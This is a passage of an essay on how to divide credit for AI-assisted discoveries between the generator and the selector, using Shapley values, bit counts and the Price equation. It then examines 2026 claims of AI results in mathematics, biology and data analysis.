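The selector supplies the reason to believe an idea. As Kronfeldner explains, Campbell and Popper held that a hypothesis is not justified by its origin. Kekulé's dream of a snake was not evidence that benzene is a ring. Similarly, the fact that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best circle program was not evidence that the program was good, since the same model had written 1,999 others.

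The generator supplies the idea's content. Lean checks whether a finished proof is valid, but the lemmas and the order of the steps come from whoever wrote it. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that generating a good solution takes deep knowledge of a subject's structure, while recognising one can rely on shallower pattern matching. People show this gap too, when they have better taste than they can explain or act on. Budd and Scarfe think the gap is far wider in AI systems, which they say produce mediocre work when generating solutions from scratch. That claim has dated quickly, since GPT-6 Astra later resolved one unsolved Erdős problem in all six of its attempts.

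Both arguments can be right, because warrant and content are different. Dividing the credit between the generator and the selector requires a common measure, such as how often the search succeeds.

### Swapping one part at a time

Suppose a good generator produces a correct solution once in 1,000 tries and a poor one does so once in a million. One selector is an exact checker, and the other picks a candidate at random. With 1,000 draws, the chances of ending up with a correct solution are:

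| | Exact checker | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good generator | 63% | 0.1% |
| Poor generator | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Replacing either the good generator or the exact checker, while keeping the other, loses almost all of the 63 percentage points. The two losses add up to about 126 points, twice as much as there was to lose, because each part made nearly all the difference when the other was already in place.

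In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation that avoids this double counting. It averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. If the good generator comes first, it adds 0.1 points and the checker then adds 63. If the checker comes first, it adds 0.1 points and the generator then adds 63. Averaging the two orders gives each part half the credit.

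Shapley shares always add up to the total gain, but they depend on what each part is compared with. If the checker is compared with a reward model that picks the correct candidate half the time when there is one, the generator's share rises to about three quarters, although neither the generator nor the checker has changed.

Researchers have replaced the generator while keeping the selector, and the reverse. Tsoukalas and colleagues kept Lean as the checker and gave their simple agent smaller language models, which solved none of the nine problems. Yu and colleagues kept the generator and changed the scoring, which raised accuracy on school word problems. Engineers can use such experiments to find which part is limiting a search, but not to assign either part a fixed share of the success.

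### Counting bits

Measured in bits, the contributions of the generator and the selector add up without any averaging. If an untrained generator would find a solution once in a billion tries, finding it takes about 30 bits, because halving a billion possibilities 30 times leaves about one. If the trained generator finds it once in 1,000 tries, selection supplies about 10 of those bits and the generator's training supplies the other 20.

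That division depends on which untrained generator is used as the baseline. In the table below, the trained generator stays the same and only the baseline changes. The first row assumes that exactly one 500-token text solves the problem and that the baseline draws each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

| Baseline | Chance per try | Total bits | From the generator | From selection | Selection's share |
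|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1 in 10^2,500 | 8,305 | 8,295 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Untrained generator | 1 in a billion | 30 | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 1 in 250,000 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| The trained generator itself | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Selection supplies 10 bits in every row, but its share ranges from almost nothing to everything. Which row to use depends on the question. The last row is useful for deciding whether to pay for 1,000 draws from an existing model, but explaining why machines can now solve such problems at all requires one of the others.

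In this example, eight of the generator's bits came from reinforcement learning. If that training used the same checker as the final search, the checker helped to supply 18 of the 30 bits, eight in training the generator and ten in choosing among its candidates.

A judge that makes mistakes supplies fewer bits. The one described earlier, which accepts 1% of the wrong candidates, supplies about 6.6 of the 10 bits the search needs, so only about one in 11 accepted candidates is correct.

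Bits measure only how improbable a find was, not how valuable it is. A thief who guesses a four-digit code gets 13.3 bits from the cash machine, while a checker that picks out one correct proof in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, even though the bank code is not the greater discovery.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a well-known way of separating selection from other causes of change. In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two terms:

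Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

In a search through programs, z is a program's score and w is the number of offspring it leaves. Δz is the average score of its offspring minus its own score. E and a bar over a letter both mean an average over the parents. The first term measures selection and is positive when programs with higher scores leave more offspring. The second term measures biased transmission, the tendency of offspring to score better or worse than their parents.

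In a small example, two circle programs score 2.40 and two score 2.60, for an average of 2.50. The search discards the lower two, and a language model rewrites each of the others twice. If the rewriting didn't change the scores, the new average would be 2.60, so the selection term is +0.10. But the four rewritten programs score 2.63, 2.55, 2.55 and 2.55, for an average of 2.57, so the transmission term is −0.03 and the total change is +0.07.

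On these figures, selection produced all of the gain in the average score, and the generator lowered it slightly. But the search now has a program that scores 2.63, and selection alone could never have got past 2.60. Price's equation describes averages, while a search for a record depends only on the best candidate. A generator that usually makes programs worse but occasionally makes one much better can lower the average and still produce the discovery.

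The mismatch is clearer in best-of-n sampling. The winner survives unchanged, so the transmission term is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole gap between the winner and the average candidate. The equation takes the candidates' average and spread as given, although the generator produced both. The equation is more useful for following a large population over many rounds, where a positive transmission term would show that the language model's rewrites improved the candidates on average.

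### When the same knowledge works twice

Measures of credit disagree partly because the generator and selector multiply each other's effects. Even a perfect selector can find a correct solution only if the generator produces one, and without a selector that solution stays buried among wrong ones. The success therefore can't be divided into a share for each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part from its width and a part from its height.

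It can also be unclear where the generator ends and the selector begins. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian (2012), Poincaré says that useless combinations never reach the inventor's conscious mind. He compares the inventor to an examiner who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination. Hadamard inferred that the unconscious must choose combinations as well as make them. He considered whether it might produce only promising ones, but replied that something must still eliminate the others, and that whatever did so would be another part of the unconscious.

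Much the same applies to a language model that tries several approaches in its reasoning before it answers. An engineer who reads the reasoning can see that the model selects among approaches as it generates. That engineer will give selection more of the credit for the same result than one who sees only the answers and counts the discarded approaches as part of generation.

Credit is even harder to divide when the same model writes and judges the candidates. Suppose a model lacks a certain fact about prime numbers. Only 1% of its proofs are correct, and as a judge it accepts every correct proof and 10% of the wrong ones. Learning the fact raises the share of correct proofs to 10% and cuts the false acceptance rate to 1%.

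| What the fact improves | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|
| Neither writing nor judging | 9% |
| Writing only | 53% |
| Judging only | 50% |
| Both | 92% |

The table shows how much the fact helps in generating proofs and how much it helps in selecting them, but both gains come from the same piece of knowledge. Splitting the credit evenly between the generator and the selector would suggest two separate contributors. Relying on the same knowledge for both steps is also risky, because a mistaken belief about primes would produce bad proofs and then approve them.

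Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both generate his idea and select it, which is the coupling that Kronfeldner describes. Heintz extends the point to people who take up a new idea. Learning a concept from someone else uses some of the same mental processes as discovering it, and he regards understanding what another person has communicated as a creative act. A scientific community that selects an idea therefore also helps generate it, because each member reconstructs and reinterprets it.

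### The person who set the problem

Valéry's division of invention between a generator and a selector leaves out whoever decided what to look for. Somebody chose the problem of packing 26 circles, defined which packings were allowed, made the sum of the radii the score and, in some runs, wrote hints.

The bit count can include some of this. If an expert's hint raises the generator's chance of success from one in a million to one in 1,000, the hint is worth about 10 bits. Suppose the untrained generator would have succeeded once in a billion tries. The total is then about 30 bits, with 10 each from training, the hint and selection. A report that mentioned only the model and the checker would implicitly credit them with the expert's 10 bits.

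Credit for changing the search space is harder to measure. Gideoni and colleagues improved their bound in the uncertainty inequality by allowing more polynomials. If nothing in the old space could match the new bound, the chance of reaching it there was zero, and no finite number of bits would have been enough. Counting bits would then give the people who widened the space an infinite share of the credit. The method fails entirely when someone replaces the question with a better one, because the old and new questions have no common solution whose probabilities could be compared.

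Constraints can contribute too. Bertrand quotes Valéry's observation that strict conditions spare an artist many delicate decisions and sometimes prompt inventions that complete freedom never would. Budd and Scarfe attribute much of AI's recent progress to constraints that people have added from outside, and stress that the understanding in those constraints belongs to those people. They say human creators also need constraints but can provide their own.

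The framer can even deserve all the credit. Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, discusses painting by numbers, which the philosopher Berys Gaut uses to mark a limit of creativity. Someone who fills in every numbered area correctly produces a picture that another person has already designed. Other rules leave room for judgement. A poet who writes a sonnet did not invent the form but still has to find the words. The circle problem is much closer to the sonnet, since the script fixes what counts as a packing but leaves all 78 numbers open.

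### Luck and achievement

All these measures concern causes, and a cause need not deserve credit. A lottery winner caused the win by buying the ticket, but winning was not an achievement. Mathematicians who disagree about naming an AI system as an author disagree partly about this distinction.

Gaut excludes pure luck from creativity. If an artist knocks over a pot of paint and it lands on a canvas as a beautiful picture, the artist has not been creative. Gaut does allow that making good use of an accident can be creative, and describes serendipity as "the skilful use of chance, not pure luck." According to Bertrand, the nineteenth-century philosopher Paul Souriau thought that chance was the true principle of invention, but that inventors still deserved credit because they had at least searched on purpose.

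Souriau's point fits deliberate sampling well. If a generator succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a person who draws one candidate and finds it correct has been lucky. A team that plans 5,000 draws and checks them all with an exact checker has a 99% chance of success. Each draw is still as unlikely to be correct, but the team's success is not luck, and the people who estimated the odds and built the checker can take credit for it. A search can also succeed by accident even when the generator is good, for example if a judge that simply favors long proofs happens to pick the only correct one.

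Gaut also denies that mechanically searching through every available combination is creative. His example is Charles Goodyear, who mixed raw rubber with one substance after another until he discovered vulcanisation, which makes rubber durable. Helliwell doubts that the example fits. Goodyear had no systematic procedure, and he reportedly made the discovery when he dropped a mixture onto a hot surface, so his case looks more like blind variation with a lucky accident. Helliwell adds that a truly systematic search requires some understanding, either of which options are worth combining or of what would count as success. This is a fair reply to Gaut, but that understanding usually belongs to the person who designed the search.

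Another of Gaut's examples separates the generator from the selector more clearly. Some chimpanzees keep painting a picture until a trainer, choosing a moment when it looks good, takes it away. Gaut thinks the animal is not creative because it doesn't evaluate its own work. Helliwell notes reports of chimpanzees that refuse to continue once they have finished a picture, and these animals would have a better claim to creativity. A language model whose samples go straight to a script that selects among them is like the first group, while one that revises its own drafts is closer to the second.

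### AlphaGo's imagined games

A single system that contains both the generator and the selector might itself deserve the credit for an insight. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, examines this possibility for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. The game has about 10^170 legal positions, too many for any program to examine.

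AlphaGo has two neural networks. DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from strong players' games, until it predicted an expert's next move 56% of the time, and then improved it through millions of games against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. To choose a move, AlphaGo imagines many continuations of the game:

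1. The policy network suggests promising moves, and a bonus for rarely tried ones widens the search.
2. AlphaGo plays a simulated game from the new position to its end.
3. It combines the result with the value network's estimate and updates its record of the moves that led there.
4. After many such simulations, it plays the move that it has explored most often.

The policy network is the main generator here, and the simulated games and the value network are the selector. On its own, the policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that played at the level of an advanced amateur. This is a kind of swap test, and it shows that training had made the generator very skilled before any search began.

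Halina judges AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. They define insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error", where the trials that matter are those made in the world. In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a perch on a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, held it under its foot and reached down for more. It repeated this until it had the food, making no mistakes in 30 steps. Researchers who call this insight mean that the bird simulated the actions before carrying them out. AlphaGo also tests moves in simulation before it commits to one, so Halina concludes that it has this part of insight, even though it tries thousands of moves. Campbell would have agreed that AlphaGo still uses trial and error, but in simulation instead of in the world.

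The other part is an understanding of general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that carries over to new situations. Psychologists look for it by ruling out simpler explanations. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. But she sometimes went on to use the wrong end of a tool, and biologists later found that wild crows of her species naturally make hooked tools. If an inherited routine produced the hook, much of the credit belongs to natural selection rather than to Betty.

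AlphaGo lacks this kind of understanding. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns a bonus. Human players adjust to this rule easily, but AlphaGo cannot, because it has learned only the standard game. Halina therefore denies that AlphaGo has the kind of insight found in animals.

Halina still credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, Margaret Boden's term for changing the space of ideas in which people think about a problem. A Go proverb calls the second line "the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo repeatedly played along it and won. It also broke off standard sequences of moves earlier than professionals thought wise. Halina suggests that proverbs help people learn but also fix their habits, and that AlphaGo was freer because it had explored so many games.

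This conclusion gives AlphaGo slightly too much credit. The space that changed was how people thought about Go, while AlphaGo's own space, the legal moves on a standard board, stayed the same. Professionals had to study its games, work out which strange moves were good and turn them into new strategies. AlphaGo supplied the moves and strong evidence that they worked, but the players produced much of the new understanding.

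### Skill, curiosity and purpose

Gaut called the chess computer Deep Blue "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it won by examining huge numbers of positions. Helliwell thinks AlphaGo is harder to dismiss as uncreative. It cannot simulate every game, so it must select which lines to explore, and its training makes it far better informed than Goodyear was.

Gaut's account requires a creative process to show understanding or skill, and Helliwell argues that skill might be enough. Gaut describes a skill as an uncommon ability that someone can learn and practise, and that counts as an accomplishment. Machine-learning systems learn, repeat their tasks and often improve, and few can match the best. Accomplishment is harder to establish because, as Helliwell concedes, calling a system accomplished may depend on being able to hold it responsible for its work. If so, we cannot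 use skill to decide who deserves the credit, because we would have to answer that question first to decide whether the system has the skill.

Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, sets a higher standard. She accepts Gaut's principle that creative people cannot know in advance both exactly what they are aiming at and how to achieve it. A carpenter who follows a plan to build a doll's house is not being creative, but one who works it out along the way may be. A search for an unknown packing passes this test. But she argues that creativity also requires agency and curiosity, which she defines as a motivation to pursue things like truth and understanding, and concludes that the language models available in 2023 had neither. She does not rule out a creative machine in principle, and her verdict may not apply to later systems that plan and carry out long investigations.

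The psychologist Mark Runco takes a related view, calling the output of AI "pseudo-creativity" because the systems do not find their own problems or care about solving them. Budd and Scarfe reply that an aeroplane flies by a very different process from an albatross, yet nobody calls what the aeroplane does pseudo-flight. They instead criticize current systems for failing in ways that reveal shallow understanding, for example when a problem changes slightly.

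That complaint is easier to test than a lack of curiosity. Suppose a system has found a good packing of circles in a square. Researchers could ask it to predict, before any new search, how the arrangement should change in a slightly longer rectangle, and then compare its prediction with the result of a full search. A system that predicted well across many such changes would have a claim to insight in the sense of understanding, even if a person had chosen the problem and a script had picked the original packing.

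## Claims of discovery by AI, examined

By late 2026, companies and researchers had announced AI discoveries in mathematics, biology and data analysis. The evidence for these claims varies widely, but the same questions apply to all of them: what generated the candidates, how many there were, what judged them, who framed the problem, whether anyone checked the result independently, and what people understand now that they didn't before.

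The number of candidates matters more in some fields than in others. A proof that passes an exact checker is correct even if a million other attempts failed, so the failures affect only how much computation it took and how much of the credit belongs to selection. When candidates are judged by a laboratory test or a panel of reviewers, unreported failures are also a reason to doubt the result, because the winner may have scored well by chance.

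### A slightly smaller Kakeya set

AlphaEvolve's results are among the easiest to assess because Georgiev and colleagues reported on all 67 problems they tried, including those where it fell short. The three-dimensional Kakeya sets described earlier lie in a space of p³ points, where p is a prime number. The best earlier construction used ¼p³ + ⅞p² points, plus a term that grew at most in proportion to p. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points.

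The gain is small because the two large terms are the same as before. The researchers asked the search for one program that handles every prime. In describing this result, they don't say how many programs the search tried. Deep Think's proof, which AlphaProof translated into Lean, gave them a check independent of the search's scores.

Most of the understanding came afterwards. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, which explains why the remainder there grows like p^(3/2). The researchers also found that, after a simple change of variables, the four-dimensional set matched the published one exactly outside a three-dimensional part of the space. The new sets are correct and general, but this overlap makes them only slightly new. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, although its language models may have learned from it in training.

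A search for three-dimensional Nikodym sets helped in a different way, by giving the researchers a good starting point for a better construction of their own. AlphaEvolve built the sets from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The four researchers simplified the surfaces by hand and added some ideas from probability to get the better construction, which one of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, wrote up separately.

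In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", where the hard part is finding the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". The Kakeya sets fit the first description well. But they were assessing only AlphaEvolve, which improves programs against a numerical score, and other systems produced the most famous proofs of 2026.

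### The Unique Games Conjecture

In 2002, Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, made a conjecture about a kind of puzzle called a unique game. The puzzle has many variables, each of which can take one of k values. Each rule links two variables and, for any value of one, allows exactly one value of the other. If some assignment obeys every rule, a computer can easily find it by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. This method fails when even a few rules must be broken. Khot conjectured that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

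The conjecture matters because it sets limits on many practical methods. Max Cut, for example, is the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof for a problem that people had framed 24 years earlier, along with hundreds of other results from an unreleased model. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

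The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent to Aaronson, her husband, on the evening of the release. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string, so that a test can catch a false one by reading only a few symbols. The standard "long code" uses 2^k bits to encode one of k values, so one of ten values takes 1,024 bits. A noise test compares the bit at one position with the bit at a slightly altered position, and a genuine code string usually passes. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction, and that this code was neither the long code nor the later short code.

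This is strong evidence that the construction is new, since few people know the existing codes better than she does, but weaker evidence that the idea is deep, since she had had only a few hours with the paper. She found it almost impossible to read without AI help, and complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist using a different code.

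Human experts were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and at first thought they were a joke. Minzer and two doctoral students had already proved a weaker, related conjecture, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, but had not finished writing it up. They posted a 95-page paper three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

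Their proof, which also relied on a new error-correcting code, implies that even when three colours are enough to colour a network so that linked points differ, finding a valid colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. The field was therefore already moving towards results of this kind, and Moshkovitz had never doubted that Khot's conjecture was true. But nobody seems to have foreseen the route OpenAI's model took.

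Some results in the release had stronger support than others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) marks which of the results in theoretical computer science have Lean proofs, and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and corrected another 14. A proof checked only by the system that generated it is still a candidate, even when it is published alongside proofs that Lean has accepted.

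### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. About 2.2 × 10^18 primes lie below 10^20, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate for that range is off by at most about 18 billion.

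Alpöge published the proof as Lean code. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet written a conventional paper. The announcement in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) came a day later, after several independent checks. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so people can confirm that it is the right theorem without reading the proof.

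The generator in this case was partly human. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Wang and colleagues recount that earlier in the year an unreleased Claude model had proved a weaker result, that more than two-thirds of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function are simple and lie where the hypothesis places them. The announcements don't establish whether the full proof built on that result.

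Mathematicians learned a great deal at once, even without understanding the proof. They had already derived many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and those theorems no longer need that assumption. But knowing that a theorem is true doesn't explain why, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans.

A shorter version, posted five days after the announcement, may help. Michael Rubinstein confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this version is also correct. It cuts the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page. A team of specialists could study a proof of that length, although they would still have to find the main ideas among the details.

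Other AI results are much easier to check by hand, such as Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Wang and colleagues also mention. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point of a space to a new position. It says that if a certain determinant, which measures how the rule stretches volumes, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials can reverse the rule. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the rule sends two different points to the same place. The check is short enough to follow line by line, but it doesn't show how anyone could have thought of the polynomials.

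The 2025 remark was about AlphaEvolve, which produced neither the Unique Games proof nor the Riemann proof, so the proofs don't contradict it. They do show that the remark can't be extended to AI in general. Moshkovitz's unfamiliar code, in particular, doesn't sound like a new combination of standard ideas.

### Counting the failures

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group dealt with one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is more useful than a list of successes because it gives other mathematicians some idea of what to expect from such a model on their own problems. However, the rate depends on which problems were chosen, and a list with more easy ones would have produced a higher rate.

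Willison (2026) noticed a gap of this kind in August, when OpenAI published ten results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The company didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had spent up to $2,000 on each of 200 problems to get those ten results, each result would have cost up to $40,000 with the failed attempts included.

The number of attempts per problem appears to be unpublished for both the October release and the Riemann proof. A company can run the same prompt many times, so a result from one prompt to one agent may have taken more than one attempt. But there is no good reason to assume that these proofs came from mass sampling. The agent may have found them on most runs, perhaps after trying and dropping many approaches in its own reasoning.

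The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about this problem using ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. After verifying the first proof, OpenAI measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of computation. Such success rates help readers estimate how much a proof owes to selection.

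### Curves with many independent points

The search for elliptic curves of high rank resembles the circle problem more than the Riemann proof. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. The tangent at one such point, (3, 5), meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and drawing more tangents and lines through pairs of known points produces infinitely many more. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

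*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which starts with a family of curves that all have many independent points and looks for members with extra ones. These lower bounds can be checked exactly, because a calculation can prove that 32 points on a curve are independent, and so that its rank is at least 32.

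These records are correct and new, but Elkies supplied much of the insight 20 years earlier by finding a search space where good candidates are unusually common. The new curves also leave open the main theoretical question of whether ranks have an upper limit. A curve of rank 32 rules out a limit of 31, but no list of examples could show that there is no limit. Of the 2026 successes discussed here, this one comes closest to what Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve was good at.

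### Hypotheses for the laboratory

No exact checker exists for a claim about a disease, so Google's co-scientist uses a language model to judge hypotheses before the more expensive laboratory tests. *Accelerating scientific discovery with co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., *Nature*, 2026) describes the system. A scientist states a research goal, and language-model agents propose, criticise and revise hypotheses. In a tournament, a language model compares hypotheses in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings that guide which ones the system develops further. Scientists then choose a few to test in the laboratory.

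The tournament measures how convincing a hypothesis looks to a language model. The AI ratings of unfinished proofs described earlier had the same weakness, but Lean could reject a bad proof in the end. A laboratory test can also reject a bad hypothesis, but it takes far longer and gives noisier results, so most highly rated hypotheses are never tested this way.

The 2025 preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* reports three kinds of laboratory evidence. Some of the drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells at doses realistic in patients. Some of its proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue, were supported by experiments on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. The system also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, which matched experimental results that a research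 group had not yet published.

According to Li, a successful test shows that a hypothesis holds up under the reported search and laboratory conditions, but not that the drug is a proven treatment or that the mechanism is generally established. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in patients.

Crediting the system also requires a comparison. Suppose a fifth of the drugs that specialists would consider plausible inhibit these cancer cells. If the specialists picked five such drugs without the system, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked. A success or two among a handful of tests is therefore only weak evidence that the tournament added anything. A more convincing experiment would test the system's top suggestions alongside the specialists' own and some that the tournament had ranked low, without telling the people running it which is which.

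The bacterial case avoids some of these problems, because the answer already existed and the system couldn't have read it. But someone might have foreseen the answer. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (New Scientist, 2025) points out that the system had received an earlier paper by the same group, which explained that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had assumed that the tails must come from viruses in the same cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked this assumption. That could still help scientists, since an assumption everyone shares is hard to notice. However, one success doesn't show how often ignoring such assumptions produces useful results.

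### A detector borrowed from superconductivity

Xu and colleagues used their screened, limited-information search to design programs for several scientific tasks. One task was to detect anomalies, or unusual records, in a table of data using at most 10,000 adjustable parameters. The winning program borrowed an idea from the physics of superconductors, in which electrons form pairs. In one unusual state, the two kinds of electron are mismatched and the pairing strength rises and falls across the material like a wave.

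The program replaces the two kinds of electron with two scores. One measures how extreme each value in a record is, and the other measures how far the whole record lies from the bulk of normal data. The program pairs the scores through a wave-like adjustment along the direction in which they disagree most, rather than simply averaging them. It then smooths the result across similar records and adds it to the combined score. The program reached 0.679 on the benchmark, compared with 0.629 for the best program from SimpleTES alone and 0.491 for Isolation Forest, the strongest standard method.

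The winning proposal for anomaly detection borrowed a mechanism from superconductivity, but that is no evidence that the mechanism helped. The language model's instructions for proposing ideas were to find a paper in a given field and transplant its single core mechanism, so every proposal of this kind has a borrowed mechanism, including those that fail.

Researchers could test whether the physics matters by removing the wave and keeping everything else. If a version that only averaged the two scores and smoothed the result also reached about 0.68, the physics would be unnecessary. If that version did worse, they could replace the wave with a random adjustment of the same size to check whether any disturbance would work. Xu and colleagues did not run this test. In the experiments described earlier, they removed other parts but left the borrowed mechanisms in place.

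The simpler version might well score only a little lower. It would still combine two measures of abnormality and smooth over similar records, which are both ordinary ways to improve a detector. The search also generated about 1,600 proposals and used the same four datasets to measure those that passed screening, so some of the 0.05 lead over SimpleTES may be due to selection. A fair comparison would use new datasets and spend equal effort on tuning the simpler version.

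It is clearer why the winning program for ranking genes by their activity across a tissue should work. It borrows a method that chemists use to find the easiest path between two states of a molecule, and treats the gradual smoothing of a gene's activity as a path. If the activity is pure noise, that path is already the easiest one, but a real pattern bends it, and the size of the bend is the gene's score. This explanation can be tested by moving a gene's measurements to random positions in the tissue, which should bring its score close to that of noise. The detector's analogy gives no comparable reason to expect a wave in a table of medical or satellite data.

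### When judgement is the product

Some research has no final test, and its value lies in asking a good question, choosing a sensible method and noticing which finding matters. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model fully met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did, however, reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

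The failures involved both generation and selection. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, so their candidates varied little. They were also poor at identifying the key findings and rated their own output above better human work. Generating more candidates would not have solved this, because a model that overrates its own work would be a poor judge of them. Checking the same year's proofs did not depend on a model's judgment in this way, because Lean gives the same result whoever wrote the proof.

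Epoch AI's result is also limited as a general measure because the tasks came from one organisation and its own staff set the standard. The grades therefore partly measure how well a model matches their way of working. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results is still informative, because the same graders applied the same standard to both.

Human judges can be wrong about ideas too. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology to write research ideas and review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. Reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible. The model had generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 5% were distinct, and a language model had helped rank them. The study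 therefore compared a few selected machine ideas with ideas that people had written one at a time.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper about it, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. After execution, scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI-generated ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

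The reviewers probably rewarded the machine's ideas for qualities that show up in a proposal but not in its results. An unfamiliar combination of methods looks novel on paper, and only an experiment reveals that one of the methods does nothing. The two studies tested language models that are now old, so current ones may do better. But the gap raises doubts about how proposals are judged as much as how they are generated, and a better model's proposals would be no easier to judge before someone has tried them. The gap also suggests caution about the co-scientist's tournament, which ranks hypotheses before anyone has tested them.

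### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, before the Unique Games and Riemann proofs appeared, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

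This is close to Campbell's law. Solving famous problems used to be a good sign of understanding, because people could rarely do it without developing new ideas that others could learn from. A system that people select for solving problems may solve them without producing ideas that anyone can use. Aaronson's account of the October release fits the medallists' worry, since almost no human had understood any of the proofs a day later.

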